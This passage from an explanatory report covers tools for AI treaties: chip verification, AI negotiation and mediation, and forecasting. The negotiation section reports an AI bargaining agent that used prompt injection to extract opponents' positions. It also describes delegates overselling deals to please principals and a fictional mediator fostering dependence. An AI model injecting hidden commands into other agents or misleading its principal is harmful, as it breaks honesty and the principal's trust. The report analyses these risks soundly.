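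Under some of these agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's ready-to-use weapons. Under others, they combined satellites with declarations and on-site inspections. AI may help analysts sort satellite images faster, but the images must show something recognisable. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips have no notable physical features and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. They think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not base a verification system on such searches. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

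### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can help prove its location. A server in a known place sends it an unpredictable message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. Each measurement places the chip inside a circle around the server, so measurements from several servers narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap.

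Location verification is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has confirmed it is developing a version. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

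The location is often rough, however. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the idea on a rented cloud chip, using timings from 30 measuring points. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The test accepted the true site and ruled out nine of 11 false ones. A circle of that size around Singapore includes Hong Kong, so a verifier worried about smuggling into China would need servers much closer to the chips.

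An owner can add delay to make a chip seem further away, which widens the circle it could be in. Verifiers can draw tighter circles by assuming signals move at ordinary internet speeds, but then an owner with a fast private line can make the chip seem closer than it is. The method works only while the chip is running and connected, so it can't track a chip in transit or in a warehouse.

A deeper weakness is that anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can leave a decoy in the approved data centre to respond in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. In their prototype, many parts of the chip race to update a counter, and the order in which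 they succeed differs from chip to chip. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and two runs identified it every time.

The method depends on millisecond timing, but each run took about 2.9 seconds. A cheat who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel an extra 2,900 kilometres each way. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk, and they don't yet know whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or heat up.

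Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective and say they could be in place in about a year. Scher and Thiergart think secure versions are at least two years away. Both may be right, because a state with a chip laboratory is much harder to guard against than a smuggler.

### Telling training from inference

Once verifiers know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. They could ask a data centre to account for all its chip-hours, then check that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. One way to check the account is to measure power use, because training and inference draw electricity in different patterns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* shows how well this can work on a single chip.

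This 2026 study used a probe clamped to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models new to the detector. It also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, a toughened detector still caught training at least 99% of the time without having been trained on examples of that disguise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings that the chip itself reports, and 59 of its 93 training workloads are disguised. An owner who controls the chip's software could fake those readings, which is why an external probe is attractive.

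These detectors learn from examples of training, so a new disguise can defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that earlier classifiers' detection rates fell to between 43% and 88% against some unfamiliar disguises, though a second test restored one of them to at least 98%. Kimpson's detector learns only what the permitted work looks like and flags everything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

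The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work that sets its alarm threshold. Kimpson showed that an owner could keep the detector from catching one kind of hidden training by slipping just 90 seconds of training into that recording. The detector then raised no alarm on permitted work, so the verifier had no warning that the detector had failed. Inspectors would have to control what the chips run during the recording. Kimpson also didn't test an owner who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

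False alarms could become a burden at scale. If 10,000 separately monitored chips each gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. Using one sensor for a whole building would avoid this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies how a verifier might use a facility's total power to detect whether training has replaced some of the inference in its declared workload.

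Some cruder methods limit what chips can do, so there is less to detect. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough for text going in and out but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't need to see any code.

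A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a data centre so that inspectors can compare it with the owner's declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. The design makes it harder to carry the results of secret work out of the building, but doesn't directly prevent the work. Others would still have to search for hidden transmitters and re-run the recorded computations.

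### Training records that an inspector can re-run

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proof-of-learning, a method in which a developer keeps a record of how it trained a model. The developer regularly saves the model's internal numbers and notes which data it used between saves. An inspector then repeats a few segments of the training and checks that the results match the record. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

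Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a version to help researchers trust one another's results. Their system records compact fingerprints of the model before and after each training step, and of the data and the training software's internal state. It links these records in a chain, so that nobody can alter one later without breaking the chain, and replays randomly chosen steps. On a model with about two billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

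If the system replays each step with 1% probability, a developer who falsifies 300 steps has about a 5% chance that none of them will be replayed. If the developer needs to falsify only ten steps, that chance rises to about 90%. Liu and Sharma therefore designed the fingerprints so that a developer can't hide a change by confining it to a few of the model's numbers.

Their practical version assumes that the developer can't forge, copy or alter a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but a state laboratory would have the motive and skill to attack the program. A purely mathematical proof would need less trust, but *OVIG* (2026), another study of replay checks, describes such proofs as still costly and hard to use for routine training of large models.

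Re-running also requires a shared facility that both sides trust to prevent theft of the model or tampering with the result. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve. Even a perfect record of one training run contains no information about a second run on other chips, so the records are useful to a treaty only alongside a reliable count of chips and chip-hours.

### Trusted hardware that signs statements

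Many modern processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where programs can run without the machine's owner seeing or changing them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what runs there, a process called remote attestation. The processor measures the program it has loaded and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program both sides agreed on.

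Signing is fast. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that covers both ordinary processors and AI chips, the full procedure took about 1.18 seconds, roughly 1.3% longer than the hardware's built-in version.

A verifier could use the same hardware to test a secret model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) demonstrates a prototype that runs the auditor's test on the developer's model inside the sealed area, where the hardware certifies the result. The prototype was slow, largely because it ran on ordinary processors, and it needed a compressed version of the model. A finished version on suitable AI chips might take about five times as long as an unprotected test. Even then, a certificate can prove only that a particular model received a particular score. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still young, so a genuine result may be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

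The signature is also only as trustworthy as the chip that makes it. Rivals may suspect a manufacturer of building in a back door, and an owner with laboratory tools may be able to extract the signing key. Running the test on several makers' chips would help both sides trust the result, but the model could leak if any one maker's chip were compromised.

A stronger design puts a separate guard processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. The guard checks and records what the chip does, and destroys the secrets it stores if someone opens the case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that better protection for the key would also make location checks much more trustworthy. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a version for location checks would take one to two years, and that manufacturing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another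 year.

### Buterin's hardware pause

Buterin proposes using trusted hardware to stop AI chips as well as monitor them. Each industrial AI chip would contain a security component that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or an army.

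Withholding the signatures would cut computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, as he proposes. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He expects the mechanism to burden developers little until somebody uses it, and he likes that connecting weekly would be a nuisance, because this would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

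The size of the cut depends on the share of the world's computing power that comes from chips with the component. If that share is 80%, stopping them all removes 80%. Suppose that no chips have the component at first, but every new chip does, all old chips stay in use, and total computing power doubles every year. The old chips' share would then halve each year, so it would take more than three years before a stop could remove 90% of computing power, and nearly seven before it could remove 99%. Fitting the component to existing chips would be faster, if inspectors could find them.

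Requiring all three signatures also gives each body the power to halt industrial AI everywhere, by choice or by accident. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one accidental stop in a year would be about 14%. A grace period would reduce that risk. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Buterin's design instead lets one body force a stop alone. That makes a pause easier to start when one body sees a danger that the others deny, but governments may be reluctant to accept it.

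### The confidential auditor

Most of the methods so far answer narrow questions, such as whether a chip is in Singapore. A confidential auditor could take on broader ones, such as whether a developer's code, messages and purchases suggest it is preparing a forbidden training run. It would ask the inspected side for any data that seemed missing. It would then send both sides its answers and an assessment of how complete the data was and whether anyone had tried to distort the result. Its operator would then delete the data.

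Trusted hardware could keep the data secret and prove which AI system had examined it. The AI would judge the data, and this part is less mature than the hardware. *Attestable Audits* covers only the easier case of a fixed test. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system that both sides trust would be very useful for checking complex claims without exposing secrets, but that this depends on the technology developing favourably.

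The main objection is spoofing. An AI auditor sees only what it is given, so a state could prepare a second set of records with years of invented messages and logs, which AI makes easier to forge. The inspected side is also unlikely to trust an auditor it hasn't been able to examine, but if it has a copy, it can test forgeries in private until one passes.

Auditors can partly counter forgery by checking documents against one another and against facts outside the forger's control, such as a chip maker's sales records, readings from a power meter that inspectors installed, or the memories of employees chosen at random for interviews. The forger has to keep thousands of documents consistent with all of this, and the auditor needs to find only one serious contradiction. For video inspections, where an AI-generated feed might replace the real one, Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend unpredictable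 requests and additional sensors, so that a cheat would have to fool several systems at once.

Genuine archives also contain contradictions, so an auditor that treated every contradiction as fraud would accuse honest developers. To test how well AI systems can tell the difference, researchers could give an auditor a mixture of real and forged archives, have a well-funded team improve the forgeries, and count how many forgeries the auditor misses and how many real archives it wrongly flags. Until such trials go well, an auditor is best used to help human inspectors decide where to look. Law and finance are safer places to start. For example, an auditor could check that a company has withheld only privileged documents from a court.

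### How ready each method is

An agreement signed in the coming year would have to rely mainly on registers, cameras, inspectors and information from staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the most readily available methods, though nobody knows how well they would work when employees are loyal. They also expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Baker found that all the strongest inspection systems in nuclear history grew out of weaker ones, which gives some reason to begin anyway.

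| Method | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Register, inspections and cameras | Usable now at declared sites | Governments must grant access, and cheats can use undeclared sites |
| Delay-based location checks | About a year away for use against smugglers, at least two for use against states | Rough locations and keys that an owner may extract |
| Chip fingerprints | Early prototype, tested on 24 chips | Unknown stability and a slow, variable response |
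| Power monitoring | Early prototype on single chips | Corrupted recordings, and false alarms at scale |
| Training records with partial re-running | Working prototype for a model with two billion parameters | No shared facility for re-running, and no evidence about other chips |
| Signed statements from trusted hardware | Available in current chips, but too weak against a state | Physical attacks and suspected back doors |
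| Guard processor in a tamper-proof case | Two to three years from a serious start | Both sides must trust the design and manufacture |
| Hardware pause | Proposal | Existing chips lack the component, and each signatory could stop them all |
| Confidential auditor | Ready for low-stakes trials, not for treaties | Forged evidence and unproven judgement |

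## Negotiation and mediation tools: how they work and how ready they are

Forethought's design sketches describe AI tools that could help parties reach an agreement: a delegate that bargains for one party, a neutral mediator that serves all of them, and a facilitator that helps a larger group find where its members agree.

### Delegates, mediators and facilitators

A delegate starts by reading background documents and questioning its principal, the person or organisation it represents. It uses the answers to model what the principal wants and which concessions the principal would mind least. It then considers how the other parties are likely to behave, picks a strategy and makes offers. If something important comes up and the delegate can't confidently predict the principal's view, it asks the principal. Finally, it presents a proposed deal and explains why getting more would be hard, and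 the principal decides whether to accept.

An AI mediator talks privately to each party or its delegate. It looks for terms they would all approve of, and proposes them without revealing what anyone told it. Suppose one government cares most about keeping its current AI models running, and another about limiting new data centres. Neither wants to admit its priority first, because the other side would then demand more in return. A mediator that knows both priorities can propose that each side concede on the issue it cares less about. Forethought suggests that a trusted third party run the mediator and, when the stakes are higher, that it use open code and cryptographic protection so the parties don't have to trust the operator as much.

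An AI facilitator could serve a group of between three and 300 people. It would interview each person briefly in private, map the arguments, and identify who is most likely to add something significant. It would then circulate a summary with a suggested next step and revise it in response to complaints until people approved it, using more rounds for more important decisions. Scientists from several countries might use a facilitator to draft a joint statement on AI risk.

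Forethought considers facilitation the most achievable of its coordination designs, followed by automated negotiation. That order makes sense because people looking for common ground usually have less reason to mislead the system than rivals dividing up costs.

### Why a mediator can't rescue every deal

Even a perfect mediator would miss some deals that would benefit both sides. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an object is worth to them. If their possible valuations overlap, so that neither can be sure a trade would benefit both, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade. The proof assumes that both sides take part voluntarily and that no outsider subsidises them.

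Their standard example also applies to a deal between governments. Suppose one government is willing to pay another to leave a data centre idle for a year. The idle year is worth *v* to the buyer and costs the owner *c*. Each figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 billion, and each government knows only its own. A deal could benefit both whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

They might each submit a secret price and, if the buyer's is higher, make the deal at the midpoint. Honest prices would produce every worthwhile deal, but each side can do better by bluffing. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the prices in billions of dollars are

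- from the buyer: 2*v*/3 + 1/12
- from the owner: 2*c*/3 + 1/4

If the idle year is worth $600 million to the buyer and costs the owner $500 million, the buyer offers about $483 million and the owner asks about $583 million. The talks fail, although a deal would have produced $100 million in gains. The two sides reach a deal only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least $250 million. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure produces larger expected gains in this example, so a cleverer mediator would not help.

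To find the cost, let *d* be the gap between *v* and *c*. Gaps of size *d* have probability density 1 − *d*, so the expected gains are

- if every worthwhile deal goes through: ∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6
- if only gaps of a quarter or more lead to a deal: the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64

The best workable procedure thus captures about 84% of the possible gains, or $141 million of $167 million on average, but it loses a much larger share of the deals. Half of all pairs of valuations would support a deal, and only 9/32 of all pairs have the gap of at least a quarter that the procedure requires, so about 44% of worthwhile deals fail. These are the deals with the smallest gains for the two governments. But if an agreement on AI also protected everyone else, losing it could do considerable harm even when the signatories had little to gain.

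The mediator could charge the buyer the owner's reported cost and pay the owner the buyer's reported value. Neither side could then improve its own price by lying, and each would receive the whole gain from the deal. But the mediator would pay out more than it took in, losing an average of 1/6 of a billion dollars per negotiation. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that honesty requires giving each side the entire gain, which takes twice as much as the deal produces.

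An international fund could cover the loss. A for-profit mediator would make matters worse, because it would earn the most by allowing a deal only when the gap was at least half a billion dollars. Three quarters of the worthwhile deals would then fail, and the total gains would halve. This is a reason to have a public body or charity run a mediator between states, or at least not to pay the mediator a share of each deal.

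### Ways to reduce the loss

The theorem assumes that neither side can prove its valuation, according to lecture notes from Ohio State University. A confidential auditor that could verify both valuations would remove the reason to bluff, and the mediator could then set a price between the two figures. The auditor might not need exact figures. If it could certify that the idle year was worth more than $500 million to the buyer and would cost the owner less than that, both sides would gain from a price of $500 million.

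Only part of a government's valuation can be checked against records, though. An auditor might confirm what the idle chips would have earned, but it couldn't confirm how much a leader fears falling behind. Verification would therefore reduce the room for bluffing without eliminating it.

Another remedy is to bargain before either side knows which role it will have. In an example from the Ohio State notes, two people each own half of an object. Both report what the whole is worth to them, and the one who reports the higher figure buys the other's half for a third of that figure. Someone who exaggerates might have to buy at a high price, while someone who understates might have to sell at a low one. The incentives to exaggerate and understate cancel out, so both people do best by reporting honestly, and the object always goes to the person who values it more. For AI, this suggests that rivals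 should agree on how to share a joint research facility while neither knows who will need it most. This would be a reason to negotiate early, provided the rivals' interests are still uncertain enough.

According to the textbook chapter, the loss per trader shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers in a market grows. But only a few states and companies develop the most advanced AI, so they can't expect to benefit much from this.

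The theorem also assumes that each side values an extra dollar the same however much money it has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxes that assumption and shows that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the parties' preferences too strongly. Negotiators also often add issues to a deal, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) examines when two parties can trade two assets without losing worthwhile deals. Real treaties cover many issues, so the 84% figure is best read as an illustration of the problem rather than a forecast.

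Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes benefit from misleading a mediator. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, gains little, or is hard to do well because the parties can't tell when it would help. Better AI could reduce that difficulty, since an AI delegate may be able to work out an advantageous bluff that a human negotiator would never find.

### What the experiments found

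The best-known experiment on facilitation tested the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a policy question. One AI model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Members' views also tended to move closer together, and the results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly in Britain.

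This is good evidence that AI can draft statements that people with different opinions will endorse. However, the participants didn't have to give anything up or carry out what they had endorsed, so they had little reason to misrepresent their views.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation in a dispute over a basketball jersey. Each of 164 people played the seller, and an AI model played a buyer who claimed to have received the wrong jersey. The two sides argued over a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra, depending on how well the settlement matched the priorities they had stated. Hale and Gratch randomly gave each seller an AI mediator, a human mediator with no special training, or no mediator.

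| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Compared with no mediator, the AI's true effect could plausibly range from a 25-point fall in the failure rate to an 11-point rise. Researchers would need roughly 800 disputes in each group to detect a seven-point difference reliably.

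The AI did mediate differently from the human novices. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, against 7% for the novices, and sellers' messages became less negative after it stepped in. When the two sides' priorities left more room for trade-offs, the AI also seemed to help them gain more in total than the human mediators did, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Both the AI and the human mediators could see each side's stated priorities, so the experiment tested how well a mediator finds good terms once it knows what people want. It largely left out the harder problem of getting rivals to reveal their priorities.

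*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) covers an earlier stage, when a mediator prepares one person for the talks. By participants' own reports, the AI system raised their trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did. It was better at inferring their preferences, a skill a delegate would need. Its typical error was 0.61, against 0.95 for the humans, but this comparison comes from a single scenario.

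*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI agents bargaining with each other. It describes a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, producing about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so the patterns in the results are more informative than the absolute scores.

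Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also earned more overall, although they got less from each deal. Agents with more forceful instructions earned more per deal, but there was less total value for the two sides to share. The competitors chose their own instructions, so warm agents may also have differed in other ways. Still, a government that judged its negotiating agent only by the terms of completed deals might choose one that too often failed to reach a deal.

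The agent with the best overall record reasoned at length before bargaining and kept its notes hidden from its opponents. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint value and the 93rd for claiming value for itself. Human negotiators also benefit from preparation, but an AI can prepare for thousands of small negotiations that nobody would have time for. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using automated negotiation in 2022 to revise supplier contracts that its staff couldn't have handled one by one.

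### From household goods to treaties

There seems to be no controlled trial yet in diplomacy or peace mediation. *ProMediate* (2025) tests AI mediators in negotiations with several parties, which is somewhat closer to the structure of treaty talks. It measures how far consensus moves and how quickly the mediator responds, in scenarios of varying difficulty. But the parties are simulated, so success doesn't show that real ones would accept the terms.

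Some results should carry over to diplomacy better than others. Finding trades across many issues is largely a search problem, so AI could be more useful for treaties, which have more issues than a dispute over a jersey. The effect on emotions is less likely to carry over, because diplomats usually negotiate on instructions and may show anger deliberately. The finding that warmth helps comes from single encounters, whereas states deal with each other for decades and may punish a counterpart that was friendly but unreliable.

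States also lack the clear preferences that experimenters assign to participants or collect in a survey. A defence ministry and a trade ministry may want different things, and the head of government may not decide between them until the last night of the talks. Even the jersey sellers, who had only four issues to rank, gave rankings before and after the dispute that correlated only moderately.

### What the technology still lacks

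The first problem with an AI delegate is keeping it faithful to its principal, the person or government it represents. Forethought describes getting AI systems to serve a person's deeper interests, rather than please them in the moment, as an unsolved problem. For example, a delegate that learned from its principal's approval might oversell a weak deal. In a government, that approval would come from officials who may have moved to other jobs before the deal's faults appeared.

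A mediator can go wrong in the same way. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a fictional company whose software helps governments negotiate treaties and learns from how much they use it. The software keeps settling short-term disputes in ways that satisfy the staff involved, but the agreements grow so complicated that governments can't manage foreign affairs without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. The story shows why frequent use and satisfied users would be poor measures of success, though it isn't evidence that this will happen.

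Judgement is also hard when the parties disagree about the future. Suppose two governments each think they have an 80% chance of leading in AI by 2035. A treaty that gives the eventual leader control of a shared system would appeal to both, but at most one can be right. Critch and Russell note that a mediator may have to choose between terms that look good to both sides now and terms that will treat both fairly over time. They see no way to remove this conflict except by removing the difference in beliefs, which is a task for forecasting tools.

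Security is the tools' most serious weakness in high-stakes negotiations. In the tournament, the agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Newer models may resist that trick, but an intelligence service would have more time and skill than a competition entrant, and could attack the servers as well as the conversation. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today. Using one AI model for every delegate and the mediator would add another danger, since they would all share its blind spots and any bias towards one side.

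### Will negotiators use them?

These tools might go unused even if they work well. A government would hesitate to tell a mediator built in a rival's country how far it would compromise, and no delegate can commit a parliament to ratifying a deal. Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business does. It also warns that confidential mediation could help cartels and plotters, which gives regulators a reason to be wary.

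A reader of the sketches worried that if delegates must tell the truth, they may lose to humans who exaggerate, withhold information or plan to break the deal, so nobody would want to be the first to use one. The table uses the data-centre example to show how large this disadvantage could be. It gives one side's average gain, in millions of dollars, when each side submits a price and they split the difference. A side that bluffs is assumed to know whether the other is honest.

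| | The other side reveals its true limit | The other side bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| This side reveals its true limit | 83 | 37 |
| This side bluffs | 111 | 70 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a lone honest side gets only about half of what it would have got by bluffing too.

One Forethought author replied that a truthful delegate doesn't have to reveal everything. This answers much of the worry, because the penalty in the table falls on a side that volunteers its limit. A delegate could refuse to state its limit and offer the same price as a bluffer without saying anything false. The author also argued that honesty could become an advantage, because an AI delegate used in many negotiations can build a public record of keeping its word, which few individual negotiators have the chance to do. He wasn't certain that the first delegates would be truthful, and thought they probably shouldn't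 be if honesty would stop people from adopting them.

However, a system needs time to earn a reputation, and each new version might have to start again. A record of honest bargaining also does not protect against a government that signs in good faith and later changes its mind, so the parties would still need verification tools.

### What to entrust to them now

The tools are ready to use for low-stakes decisions. A company can let an AI agent renegotiate small supplier contracts within fixed limits, and a committee can use an AI facilitator to prepare a meeting. Mistakes in these settings do little harm, and people can usually correct them. These uses also build the track record that more cautious users will want to see.

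In negotiations between companies, or between AI developers about sharing safety results, the tools are better suited to assisting human negotiators. An AI delegate can ask its own side about its priorities and look for packages of terms the negotiators have missed. An AI mediator could also work alongside a human one, as Forethought proposes for AI arbitrators. It would see the same information and record its proposals, but the parties would follow the human mediator, and researchers could later compare the two.

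In treaty talks, a government could reasonably use AI now to prepare its own position, on computers it controls and with officials checking the results. It shouldn't yet give an autonomous AI delegate its bottom line or let a shared AI mediator hold both sides' secrets. Those uses still lack evidence from a large trial in which experienced negotiators have real reasons to lie, skilled attackers try to extract the negotiators' limits, and researchers check months later whether the agreements have held.

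## Forecasting and fact-checking tools: how they work and how ready they are

Forecasting and fact-checking tools could narrow disagreements about how dangerous an AI system is or how far ahead a rival is. They could also help when an AI system does something alarming in a test and one government sees the result as a warning while another sees it as a trick to slow its AI development.

### Knowing what the other side accepts

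Two governments can race even when both are well informed. Suppose both privately read a forecast of serious accidents and believe it, which turns the racing game from a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. Each will now hold back if it sees more than a two-thirds chance that the other will too. But a government will race if it doesn't believe the forecast, and neither knows whether the other does. If each sees only a 60% chance that the other believes it, both race, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

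Knowing that a rival accepts the forecast may not be enough to stop a government from racing. One government may be almost certain that its rival accepts the forecast, but suspect that the rival is unsure whether the first government does. It should then expect the rival to race out of caution, and so it races as well. The two governments need common knowledge, meaning that each accepts the evidence, knows that the other does, and knows that the other knows.

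A secret intelligence briefing can't create common knowledge, however accurate it is. A public forecast comes closer, especially if both governments approved the method before they saw the result. (Accurate information can also backfire, since in some models of a race, learning more about a rival's progress makes both sides take greater risks.)

### Scoring a forecast

Governments are more likely to accept a forecaster with a good record, and a common way to keep one is the Brier score. The forecaster gives a probability *p* that an event will happen. The outcome *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is

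(*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who sees an 80% chance that a developer will release a model by June scores 0.04 if the release happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *r*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

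The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects to score 0.21. Claiming 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% to every question.

### AI against skilled human forecasters

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters on market questions, which come from prediction platforms, and dataset questions, which come from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Epoch AI notes that nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts, so no system can have learned them in training.

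In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several AI models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

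However, the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do now. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work to clients.

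The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with people who answer the same questions at the same time. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Results from its spring tournament suggest this could happen sooner. Metaculus combined the best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and ten professionals' forecasts into another, then compared the two on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a plausible range from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, they scored −20.03. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten finished above every individual bot.

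On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only about four months, while forecasts of AI progress often look years ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

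Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing power, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hedge funds are already buying AI forecasts, and another startup, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. So outside money would probably do little to speed up general-purpose forecasting.

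### Questions that tournaments rarely ask

A system can do well on market questions by staying close to the market price. Good Judgment notes that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that clearly beat the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either, so the weakness isn't unique to AI. It matters for coordination because no market sets an informed price on what a rival is doing in a secret data centre.

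Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious AI accident if they sign a treaty and if they don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

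Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty has no effect on accidents. Relations between two governments are calm half the time and tense half the time, and the chance of an accident is 10% in calm periods and 30% in tense ones. The governments sign a treaty in 80% of calm periods but only 20% of tense ones. The chance of an accident is then

- with a treaty: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%
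- without a treaty: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who compared them might conclude that the treaty nearly halves the risk. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the same situation with and without the treaty. Causal forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two outcomes can be observed.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Forecasts concern events that will eventually settle who was right. Many disputes are about what has already happened, and there the best-developed tool is Community Notes, X's fact-checking system. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

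predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is.
- *i*ₙ is how helpful the note seems once the other terms have explained what they can.
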